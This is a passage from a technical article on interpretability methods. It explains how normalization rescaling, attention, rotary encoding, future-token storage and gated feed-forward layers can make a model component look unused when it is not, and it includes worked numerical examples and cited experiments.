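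Restoring the state's original length after adding the vector doesn't prevent the rescaling. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares steering methods that preserve length with plain addition. It shows that adding a vector and then restoring the length is exactly equivalent to rotating the state toward the vector, if both methods aim for the same concept score. RMSNorm's output depends only on the state's direction, which restoring the length doesn't change, so the next reader receives the same input either way. Restoring the length makes a difference further on, because later layers add their outputs to a shorter state.

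### Coordinates that are large but barely read

Current language models contain a natural version of this effect. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2026) examined Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS and found that a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the others on nearly every token, whatever the text. In models that rely on these coordinates, RMSNorm's learned scale for them is tiny, for example 0.006 compared with an average of 1. The readers therefore receive very little of them directly, but the coordinates still enter the divisor at full size.

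Suppose that one such coordinate is 300 and the rest of the state has length 100. The total length is then 316, so normalization shrinks the rest to 0.32 of the size it would have without that coordinate. The learned scale reduces the coordinate's own contribution to 300 × 0.006 = 1.8, compared with 100 for the rest. In a test of the readers' folded matrices, the readers would therefore appear to nearly ignore this coordinate, but deleting it would make the rest of their input about three times as large.

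To test whether models need these large coordinates, Qiu and colleagues trained a series of two-billion-parameter models. Training failed when they capped all activations at 100. With a cap of 1,000, training finished, but with a slightly higher loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. These results alone don't isolate the effect of rescaling, because a cap also directly changes what the readers receive. The researchers got stronger evidence by adding a learned gate after RMSNorm, which let the model rescale its states without large coordinates. In a model that already had a similar gate in its attention layers, this reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951. We would expect this result if the main purpose of the large coordinates is rescaling.

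*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same mechanism for video-generation models. Amplifying one very large coordinate at selected tokens suppressed the contributions of the attention and feed-forward layers at those tokens, and erasing it strengthened them. These models normalize a second time after computing the queries and keys. This second normalization would undo a purely uniform rescaling of queries and keys, but the value maps and feed-forward layers would still receive the rescaled state.

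### Entropy neurons

The best-studied natural case involves a few neurons, the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons with unusually large weights in a model built like GPT-2 Medium. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. One neuron in the last layer had the 15th-largest weights in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, ignores a constant added to all of them, so an analysis using only the unembedding matrix would find that the neuron did almost nothing.

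The researchers then fixed the neuron's activation at higher and higher values. The divisor in the final LayerNorm rose steeply, and so did the entropy of the output, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The rank of the correct token hardly changed. Neurons with this effect are now called entropy neurons. A second neuron, one layer earlier, writes in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.886, and raising its activation lowered both the divisor and the entropy. Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that fixing an activation doesn't show that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text. They also saw cases where raising the first neuron's activation reduced entropy.

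Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the six entropy neurons they studied in GPT-2 small write almost entirely into the unembedding's effective null space, the directions that have very little effect on the logits. The unembedding has 50,257 rows and 768 columns, enough for every direction to affect the logits, but its singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around number 755, which leaves about a dozen directions in this space. Before computing the space, the researchers subtracted each column's mean over the vocabulary, because softmax ignores a shift that is equal for all tokens.

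Other models may not have an equally clear null space. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in dropout, a training technique that randomly sets parts of the residual stream to zero. The version trained with dropout had smaller singular values, especially among the lowest ten or so. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout encourages the model to store information redundantly, which leaves some directions nearly unread.

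### Holding the divisor fixed

An experiment can separate the effect of rescaling from the effect of what the matrix reads by making the same intervention twice, once with the divisor recomputed as usual and once with it held at its value from the undisturbed run. Any effect that remains in the second run comes from what the matrix reads, and the rest comes from the rescaling.

Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. Holding the normalization divisor fixed made no significant difference to this effect for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but it removed a large part of the effect for the entropy neurons. Rescaling accounted for at most about 80% of a neuron's effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, and at most 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B, so in those last two models even the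 entropy neurons act mostly on the logits directly.

The same study measured one entropy neuron's effect during normal use. When a text repeats itself, GPT-2 small becomes very sure of what comes next, and this neuron becomes more active. The researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens and capped the neuron's activation during the second copy at its average in the first. This reduced entropy by up to 70%, and by up to 20% with shorter repeats that occur naturally in web text. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. A component in the unembedding's effective null space can therefore be useful in an unaltered model.

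Many standard analyses hold the divisor fixed for convenience and so can't detect this kind of effect. Direct logit attribution, for instance, estimates a component's contribution to the logits by multiplying its output by the unembedding and dividing by the scale from the ordinary run. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates for the attention heads of GPT-2 small with the actual changes when they subtracted each head's output and recomputed the final LayerNorm. For the correct token's logit, the average error was 49% of the average true effect. The problem therefore extends beyond a few unusual neurons. Attention heads probably show it more than random neurons because a head adds a longer vector to the state than a neuron does.

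When a component enters the stream in the last layer, only the final normalization lies between it and the logits, so there is only one divisor to hold fixed. A component that enters earlier also passes through a separate normalization before each later attention and feed-forward layer, and holding only the final divisor fixed would still allow those layers' inputs to be rescaled.

### What other components in this space do

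Lying in the unembedding's effective null space isn't enough to show that a component regulates entropy. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied this space with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to write each state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction belongs to a unit called a latent. Most latents are active on few tokens, but some, called dense, are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, only 0.4% of latents were noticeably aligned with the last ten singular directions of the unembedding, but these made up 40% of the dense latents.

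Sun and colleagues removed the information along several of these directions in turn. For one latent, this changed the entropy far more than it did for 50 random latents, and the change was much smaller when they held the RMSNorm divisor fixed. Other latents in the same space had a negligible effect. The researchers speculate that these carry a different signal, perhaps one connected with attention heads' tendency to focus on the first token. A simpler possibility is that their activations are too small. By the rescaling formula, a perpendicular component a tenth as long as the state changes the scale by only 0.5%, so a direction in this space has little effect on entropy unless its activation is large.

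Entropy neurons may also affect which answer a model gives. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then had them complete the same sentence. They compared the answers before and after setting the entropy neurons in the last layer to their average activations. Among prompts where the model had first given neither the answer in the text nor the one it had learned in training, 2.5% switched to the answer in the text when this was done to 12 neurons in Phi-1.5, compared with 0.3% for random sets of 12 neurons. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% switched. Switches away from the learned answer were much rarer, at 0.4% in Phi-1.5 compared with 0.2% for random sets. The effect is real but small, and in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B it was harder to distinguish from the effect of random sets.

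Rescaling can't explain the switches in Llama-3-8B. The model always gave its most probable token, and RMSNorm has no bias, so multiplying all the logits by the same factor would not have changed which token ranked first. The answers must have changed because these neurons still affect individual logits a little, and a small change can reverse the order of two close candidates. Tighidet and colleagues also found that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than other neurons, so a search limited to neurons with large weights would miss them.

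### Models with LayerNorm removed

If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should stop working in a model whose divisor is constant. Baroni and colleagues built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the divisor in one LayerNorm at a time with its average value and fine-tuned the model between replacements, because replacing all the divisors at once ruined the model. The finished models predicted text almost as well as the originals, with the loss rising by about 0.03 in GPT-2 XL.

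After LayerNorm was removed from GPT-2 Medium, the same three entropy neurons ranked highest, and they still wrote into nearly the same effective null space of the unembedding. In the original model, setting all three to their average activations reduced entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, doing so had no measurable effect on either. A control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm still showed the effect, but more weakly than the original, so fine-tuning alone explains some of the loss of function but not all of it.

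The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's output fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The disabled neurons probably explain part of this drop, but not all the other effects of removing LayerNorm. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three entropy neurons in the GPT-2 small control model, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 2%.

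When the divisor is constant, the path from the last layer's state to the logits is linear apart from an added constant. A component in the exact null space of the unembedding then has no effect on the logits for any input, so researchers who assume a fixed null space, as they often do, are right about this one reader. The attention and feed-forward layers of these models are still nonlinear.

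## Checking attention heads and other token positions

Unlike a feed-forward layer or the unembedding, which read one token position at a time, an attention head reads many at once. Whether a component affects the head's output therefore depends on which position holds the component, which position is attending to it, and what the other positions contain.

### How one head reads a component

Let xⱼ be the state at position j after normalization. The head computes a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kⱼ = W_K xⱼ and a value vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. The score between the query at position i and the key at position j is

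sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d_head

where d_head is the head size. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ)/Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The head adds W_O Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ to the residual stream at position i, where W_O is the head's output matrix. The sum runs over position i and all earlier positions, because a language model can't attend to later ones.

The examples below add a component d to the normalized state at one position and hold the normalization divisor fixed, so d is the only change.

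A component d at position j changes the key there, and so changes the score by qᵢᵀW_K d/√d_head. This is one number per query, so each query, like a linear probe, ignores all but one dimension of the possible components, and different queries can ignore different sets. Suppose keys have two dimensions and W_K d = (2, −2). The query (3, 3) gives a score change of 0, but the query (3, 1) gives (6 − 2)/√2 ≈ 2.8, which multiplies position j's weight relative to every other position's by about 17. Only components in the null space of W_K leave the score unchanged for every query, so a test on a few prompts may find many more ignored directions than that null space contains.

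The effect of a score change also depends on position j's current weight. The slope of αᵢⱼ with respect to sᵢⱼ is αᵢⱼ(1 − αᵢⱼ), which is close to zero when the weight is close to 0 or 1. If the weight is 0.001, raising the score by 0.1 increases the weight only to 0.0011, but raising the score by 7 increases it to 0.52, a change that a local test would miss.

The component also changes the value at position j, and this change reaches position i as αᵢⱼW_O W_V d. The head passes on nothing if W_O W_V d = 0, and almost nothing if the weight αᵢⱼ is near zero, as it usually is. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, measured attention on texts of about 250 tokens from tests of math, reasoning and instruction following. Fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention, and the other 220 or more received less than 0.1% each on average. A component at one of those positions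 would look unused by that head, but a later query might put most of its weight there.

The changes to the key and the value can also interact. Suppose that W_V d = 0 but d raises the attention weight on position j from 0.001 to 0.52. The head's output now includes about half of that position's value instead of almost none. The condition W_V d = 0 therefore guarantees that the output stays the same only if W_K d = 0 too.

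If d is at position i, it changes the query, which changes every score in the sum. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, derived what happens to the ratio of two weights, αᵢⱼ/αᵢₘ. Changing the query multiplies it by

exp((W_Q d)·(kⱼ − kₘ)/√d_head)

So the change has no effect exactly when W_Q d is perpendicular to every difference between the keys present. At the first token there is only one key, whose weight is always 1, so the query has no effect. At the 20th token there are at most 19 independent differences, so at least 45 of the 64 dimensions of a GPT-2 small query have no effect. These dimensions can start to have an effect as the text gets longer.

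Luo and colleagues tested how one set of altered query vectors performed as the number of keys grew. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to put its answers in quotation marks while it looked up a fact in a long text. At 1,000 tokens, 88.5% of answers followed the format and 99.5% gave the right fact. At 16,000 tokens, these figures fell to 36.4% and 72.6%, although the unsteered model still retrieved the fact 97.8% of the time. The experiment covers only one model and one formatting task, but the result fits the formula, since a longer text contains more keys for the altered queries to match.

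The keys also determine which part of a query vector does harm. When Luo and colleagues steered the same model's queries toward behaviors such as truthfulness, its accuracy on math problems fell from 75.2% to 22.5%. In one case the model wrote that the prompt didn't give the price of a pizza, when it did. They then removed the part of each vector that moved attention away from the most heavily attended tokens, in the 20% of heads where that part was strongest. Math accuracy recovered to 66.6%, and the truthfulness score hardly changed (65.9, compared with 66.1 before the removal and 46.1 without steering). They had estimated the harmful part from the keys in a sample of texts. Samples from a single subject area worked about as well as mixed ones, which suggests that the important differences between keys are fairly similar across tasks.

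### What softmax ignores

Softmax depends only on differences between scores. Three equal scores give weights of 1/3 each. Adding ln 4 to one of them multiplies its exponential by 4, so the weights become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Adding ln 4 to all three multiplies every exponential by 4, so the weights stay at 1/3.

A vector d can therefore change a head's attention through its keys when added at one position, but not when added at every position. Adding d to every normalized state adds W_K d to every key, which changes all the scores for query i by the same amount, qᵢᵀW_K d/√d_head. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) uses this argument to prove that the bias in a key map is redundant. Torop and colleagues use it to conclude that adding a fixed vector to all of a head's keys is useless for steering. They steered queries and values instead, and got the best results in 13 of 16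 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

The cancellation requires the vector d to be present at every position the query can attend to. If d raises scores by ln 4 but is missing from the first of three equally weighted tokens, the weights become 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. This could happen when someone steers only the tokens the model generates, not the prompt.

Values behave differently from keys. The attention weights add up to 1, so the same vector added at every position passes through the value map in full, however the head distributes its attention.

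| What d changes | d at one position | d at every position |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Changes that position's score, by an amount that depends on the query | No effect, because all scores shift equally |
| Value | Passes on W_O W_V d times the attention weight | Passes on all of W_O W_V d |
| Query | Changes that position's attention, depending on the keys present | Changes every position's attention, depending on the keys present |

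Adding a vector d to the residual stream normally changes a head's queries, keys and values. If d is added at every position, the new attention score is (qᵢ + W_Q d)·(kⱼ + W_K d)/√d_head. Two of the four terms in the expanded product, qᵢ·W_K d and W_Q d·W_K d, are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax. The term W_Q d·kⱼ can vary with j, so d can still change the head's attention through the query.

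When the divisor is recomputed, even the cancellation in the keys is only approximate. Normalization shrinks a vector more where the state is longer, so adding the same vector to every residual stream state doesn't add the same vector to every key. Given the state lengths that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama-3-8B, a short steering vector's effect on the longest state's key would be about 1/46 of its usual size.

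### Rotary encoding and distance

Rotary position encoding, which Llama and many other models use, breaks the cancellation even when the divisor is fixed. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly and others slowly. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves that positions then affect the score only through the offset j − i:

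sᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀR(j − i)kⱼ/√d_head

where R(j − i) is the rotation for that offset. A vector d at every position now changes the score by qᵢᵀR(j − i)W_K d/√d_head, which differs from one j to another.

Suppose that W_K d lies in a single pair that turns by 60° per token, close to the fastest usual rate of one radian (57°). Suppose also that d raises the score by ln 4 when the query and key are at the same position. One token back, d changes the score by ln 4 × cos 60° = ln 2. Two tokens back, it changes the score by ln 4 × cos 120° = −ln 2. If the three scores were equal before d was added at all three positions, the attention weights become 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13, from nearest to farthest. Without the rotation, each weight would have stayed at 1/3.

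The set of components that don't affect one query's attention scores also changes with distance. If the pair turned by 90° per token, d would affect the same query's score at distances of 0 and 2 but not at 1 or 3. Components in the null space of W_K have no effect on the scores at any distance, because rotating a zero vector leaves it at zero. Rotary encoding doesn't rotate values, so the null space of the value map doesn't change with distance either.

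Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their derivation and write that their arguments extend to it with minor modifications. For keys, this is true only if the vector is added after the rotation, but a vector in the residual stream is always added before it.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* shows that a part shared by all keys can make a head favor tokens at one particular distance. Someone relying only on the softmax argument might delete that shared part as redundant and so remove the head's ability to favor tokens by distance.

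Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found a component of this kind in one head of Phi-1, a small model with a context of 2,048 tokens. The component is a single pair of coordinates that makes less than half a turn over the whole context. At distances up to about 50 tokens, removing the pair raises all the scores by nearly the same amount, so the softmax output barely changes. At longer distances the scores change by different amounts, and the head would attend to some distant tokens that it normally leaves out. Jonasson calculated these effects from the head's average query and average key rather than measuring them in the altered model, so they are predictions for typical tokens.

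Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, measured the effect of distance directly. They gave three models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. In the heads that draw most on the documents, they set some of the 128 query dimensions to zero. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Dimensions set to zero | Accuracy, answer in first document (farthest) | Accuracy, answer in last document (nearest) |
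|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 49% |
| 16 fastest-turning | 61% | 50% |
| 16 slowest-turning | 14% | 52% |

Testing only the nearest document would have made the 16 slowest dimensions look unused. The pattern was weaker in OLMo-2-7B, where accuracy fell from 59% to 42% for the farthest document and from 57% to 56% for the nearest. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the slowest dimensions cut accuracy to about 20% at both distances. Removing the fastest dimensions had little effect in all three models, but Chiang and Yogatama removed them only from heads that retrieve information over long distances, and heads that attend to neighboring tokens may well need them.

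### Information stored for later tokens

A component can be useless for predicting the next token because the model is storing it for a later one. Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a model should complete with "basketball". At the token "Jordan", the model combines the current token with the previous one, "Michael", and its feed-forward layers retrieve stored facts about the person, such as his connections with basketball and Chicago. The text so far doesn't determine which of these facts will be relevant later.

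Knowing the sport hardly helps predict the word right after "Jordan", so removing the basketball component at "Jordan" would probably leave that prediction almost unchanged. Four tokens later, at "of", an attention head can put a large weight on "Jordan" and copy the sport through its value map, so the same removal could change the answer. If the text had asked for Jordan's birthplace instead, the sport might never have mattered.

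In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested how often models do this kind of advance work. They distinguish two explanations for why earlier states help with later predictions. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position only because later positions will need it. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this also happens to be useful later.

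To separate the two, the researchers used what they call myopic training. In ordinary training, errors at later tokens also adjust how the model computes earlier states. Myopic training blocks this signal. Later positions can still read earlier states, but training no longer optimizes those states for later use. If pre-caching matters, a myopic model should predict worse.

On a synthetic task where pre-caching helps, the ordinary model did pre-cache. The input was a sequence of random numbers x₁, x₂, …. At each position n, the model usually had to output xₙ, but with probability p it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing the sine at the position where a number appears doesn't help with the output at that position, but it makes the later sum easy. With p = 0.01, about 90% of these sines are never needed. The ordinary model still computed them, and its error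 was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

On ordinary text, myopic training raised the loss only slightly. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture on passages of 64 tokens, and the loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't read earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33. So most of what later tokens gained from earlier states was a by-product of predicting the next token. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which suggests that pre-caching is more important in larger models. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for storing information that distant tokens could use.

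Even an uninformative token can hold a useful component. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros. Predicting the next zero is trivial, but more padding made the ordinary model more accurate, apparently because the model used those positions for intermediate steps. More padding lowered the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%.

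Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. The gap may be larger partly because their method is stricter. Wu and colleagues let later errors adjust the key and value maps that read earlier states, while Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal too. Probes for parts of speech and other simple grammar worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so the models didn't need pre-caching to learn these.

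Some components at a position help predict neither the next token nor later ones. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it may compute something at one position only because the same computation is useful at others. Rofin and colleagues studied a model trained on the board game Othello and investigated why it represented squares that didn't affect which next moves were legal. Errors on later moves contributed, but the sharing of weights between positions probably contributed more. A component that doesn't affect the next token therefore may not be stored for later use, and only a test on later tokens can show whether it is.

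Rofin and colleagues ran such a test on 14,565 sparse autoencoder latents from layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they took texts in which it was very active, set it to zero at its most active token and recorded how much the model's predictions changed over a window of ten further tokens. They then divided the total effect on later predictions by the effect on the very next one. The ratio ranged from 0.002 to 13,711. It was 0.011 for a latent that responds to the article "An", and the highest ratio was for a latent that responds to class and method definitions in code. A test of the next token alone would find almost no effect from the code latent. The researchers left out another 1,819 latents that had little effect on any token in the window, though some of these may affect tokens beyond it or have more effect in other texts.

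### Being able to read a future token is not enough

A probe can test whether a state contains information about later tokens, but the model may not use what the probe finds. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single state in Gemma 2 2B. The latents with the largest effects on later tokens contributed less to these maps than other latents did. The researchers take this as strong evidence that breadcrumbs explain why future tokens are predictable from earlier states. It doesn't show that storage is rare, since the same study found many latents that act mainly on later tokens.

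*Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming couplets, distinguishes token positions that predict the rhyme from those that affect the output. A position counts as compatible with planning if a probe can predict the second rhyme from it much better than from other positions. It counts as causally active only if replacing its state with one from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output toward that rhyme. The second test is the relevant one for deciding whether a component is unused.

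Information about a later word can also affect the next token directly. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on how the following word begins. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) trained probes on the state just before the article to predict the word after it. In late layers, the probes' top-five predictions agreed with the model's own about 90% of the time, far more often than for randomly chosen tokens. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a latent for a future token as planning only if it also changes at least one token in between. This definition suits a study of planning but is too narrow here, because the basketball component may change nothing until the model needs the sport.

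### Choosing positions, queries and later tokens

A common test changes the state at the last token of a prompt and records only the next-token prediction. This test has no later positions, so it can't detect whether a later query would have read the component. A better test places the component earlier in a text and compares the predictions at every later position with and without it. This takes little compute, because a transformer processes a fixed text in one pass and makes a prediction at each position.

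A change should be tested at the same token positions where it will be made in practice. Testing a steering vector at one token doesn't show what it will do when added at every token. The effect on keys may cancel when the vector is added at every token, while the effect on values may grow from a small fraction to the full amount. Adding the vector everywhere except the prompt or the first token is a different intervention and needs its own test.

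The later queries should vary in content and distance. For the basketball component, some texts should continue with a question about Jordan's sport, some with a question about another fact about him, and some with a different subject. In a model with rotary encoding, the same question should come soon after the name in some texts and thousands of tokens later in others. The measurement for each head should be the change in a position's score relative to the other positions' scores, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

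The number of later tokens that need checking depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that, in models trained on an artificial grammar, the computation before the first output token was informative mainly about the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths, it was informative about tokens much further ahead. An effect can also appear after a run of unaffected tokens, so such a run isn't a reason to stop checking. The test texts should be as long as those the model will handle in use. If they are shorter, the claim should state its limit, for example that removing the component had no effect on the next 500 tokens in 200 texts.

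The exception is a component that is added to the residual stream after the last attention layer has read from it. No other position can receive this component, so it can change only the next-token prediction at its own position.

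## Checking feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer multiplies the state h by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by an output matrix. As before, h is the state after normalization, with the divisor held fixed. A component of h outside the input matrix's null space may affect the layer's output on one input but not on another, because the nonlinear function determines how much of the component's effect reaches the output matrix.

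### The region that a ReLU neuron ignores

A ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b outputs ReLU(w·h + b). Suppose w·h + b = −p, with p positive, so the neuron is off. Adding d to h changes the sum to −p + w·d, and the output stays at zero as long as w·d ≤ p. The changes that don't affect the output therefore fill one side of the plane w·d = p.

Suppose a neuron has weights w = (3, 4) and a sum of −10, so its output is 0. Adding (1, 1) to the input raises the sum by 7 and leaves the output unchanged, but adding (2, 2) raises the sum by 14 and produces an output of 4. Adding (−100, −100) also has no effect, because it lowers the sum further. The shortest change that reaches the threshold is (1.2, 1.6), which has length p/‖w‖ = 2. If the neuron is already on, its output stays the same only for changes d with w·d = 0, which form the null space of its weights.

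We can calculate how far a component d can be scaled up before it switches on any inactive neuron in the layer. If a neuron is p below its threshold, adding a·d switches it on when a exceeds p/(w·d), provided that w·d is positive. Suppose three neurons are 10, 3 and 8 below their thresholds, and their values of w·d are 2, 1 and −4. The first switches on above a = 5, the second above a = 3, and the third never does. Adding up to three times d therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged, as long as every active neuron has w·d = 0. This limit applies only to one state, because a neuron may be much closer to its threshold in another.

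### Smooth activation functions

GPT-2 uses GELU instead of ReLU, and Llama uses SiLU. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). Neither is completely flat below zero, so a neuron that looks off still responds slightly:

| Change in the neuron's input | Change in ReLU | Change in GELU | Change in SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −4 to −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.070 |
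| From −4 to 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.803 |

The edge becomes a gradual slope, so a claim that a change does not affect the neuron needs a tolerance. The tolerance should apply to the layer's output, because small responses add up. If 10,000 neurons each change by 0.07, and their output vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the total change in the layer's output has a length of about 7.

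A local test can also be misleading for smooth activation functions. SiLU reaches its lowest value, −0.278, at about z = −1.28, where its slope is zero. A neuron at that point has no first-order response to any component, but raising its input by 2 increases its output by about 0.76.

### Gated layers

Each unit in a Llama feed-forward layer has two weight vectors, g and u, and outputs

SiLU(g·h)(u·h)

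The factor SiLU(g·h) is called the gate. If only u reads a component d, so that g·d = 0, adding d to h changes the unit's output by SiLU(g·h)(u·d). With u·d = 2, the change is 10 when the gate is 5 and 0.02 when the gate is 0.01. The gate can also be negative. When g·h = −1, the gate is −0.27 and the change is −0.54.

When only u reads a component, the component's effect at a given state is exactly proportional to its size. The unit's response to a tiny change therefore predicts its response to a large one, but only at states where the gate has the same value.

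Averaging over test inputs can hide a gate that rarely opens. Suppose the gate's value is 5 on one input in a thousand and 0.01 on all the others. The average is about 0.015, so the component looks almost unused even though it has a large effect on that one input. It is better to report the largest effect as well as the average, and to include inputs chosen because they open the gate.

If only g reads a component, its effect is multiplied by u·h instead, and it disappears when u·h = 0. Two components can therefore each have no effect alone but a large effect together. For example, suppose g·h and u·h are both 0, one component adds 5 to g·h, and another adds 3 to u·h. Adding either component alone leaves the output at 0, but adding both raises it to SiLU(5) × 3 ≈ 14.9.

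These cases describe single units. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has far more g vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so a component that doesn't affect one unit's gate will usually change the gates of others.

### A circuit with a hidden pathway

Grant and colleagues use the term hidden pathway for a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural states in a given context but becomes active and affects behavior during an intervention. They illustrate it with a small ReLU layer that reads four coordinates:

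- Unit 1: ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2: ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3: ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The model's score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Class A has two natural states, A1 and A2, and class B has two, B1 and B2.

The experiment adds the difference between the class averages to B states in an attempt to turn them into A states. The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

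| State | Coordinates | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 plus the mean difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 plus the mean difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B states now count as A, but B1's whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural state. The input to unit 3 is −1 at B1, and the mean difference adds 1.5, which takes it past its threshold. At B2 the input is −2, so the same vector leaves unit 3 off. The intervention may therefore only appear to isolate what separates the classes.

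The effect on B1 also depends on the vector's size. The three units' inputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 1 below threshold, and the mean difference adds 0.25, 0.5 and 1.5 to them, so the units switch on when the vector is scaled by more than 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively. A test at half the vector's size would find no effect. By contrast, the null space of this layer's input matrix is the line of multiples of (2, 0, 5, −3), and adding any of these multiples leaves the layer's output unchanged at every state.

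Grant and colleagues conclude that the mean difference crosses the decision boundary only by activating a circuit that natural states never use. That is true for B1 but not for B2, whose score comes from unit 1, which also identifies A1. They support their conclusion by showing that the decision no longer flips if the changed state is first moved to the nearest weighted average of natural A states. This is weak evidence compared with the activity of the individual units. The nearest such point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average A state, which itself scores 0 and so counts as B. Moving the changed B2 there also undoes its flip, although B2 didn't use the hidden unit.

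### When the effect depends on context

An intervention can have the intended result in every context tested and a different result elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call such effects dormant behavioral changes, and they extend the circuit to show one. A final layer now chooses among three classes, using the three units and a number c that comes from the context:

- Class A: unit 1 + unit 2 + half of unit 3
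- Class B: always 0.25
- Class C: unit 3 + c − 1

The model picks the class with the highest score and, in a tie, the one listed first. For B1 plus the mean difference, classes A and B both score 0.25, and class C scores c − 0.5. The model therefore answers A if c is at most 0.75 and C if c is larger.

| State | Answer at low c | Model answers C when c is above |
|---|---|---|
| B1 plus the mean difference | A | 0.75 |
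| B2 plus the mean difference | A | 1.25 |
| B1 or B2 | B | 1.25 |
| A1 | A | 1.25 |
| A2 | A | 1.5 |

Grant and colleagues give c = 1 as the threshold below which natural states never lead to class C. But at c = 1, class C's score on natural states is only 0, and it can't win with a score of 0.25 or less. The natural threshold is therefore 1.25, so the changed B1 gives an answer that no natural state would give when c is between 0.75 and 1.25, a range twice as wide as their figures imply.

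At c = 1, for example, the unchanged B1 leads to the answer B and both natural A states lead to A, but the changed B1 leads to C. An experiment that kept c below 0.75 would have shown only the intended switch from B to A. Unit 3 was active throughout, but it didn't produce the wrong answer until the context added enough to its effect.

### Joining an ignored direction to a dormant one

An intervention can also open a hidden pathway through a direction that is partly in a null space. Makelov and colleagues studied this in the hidden units of feed-forward layers, which only the output matrix reads.

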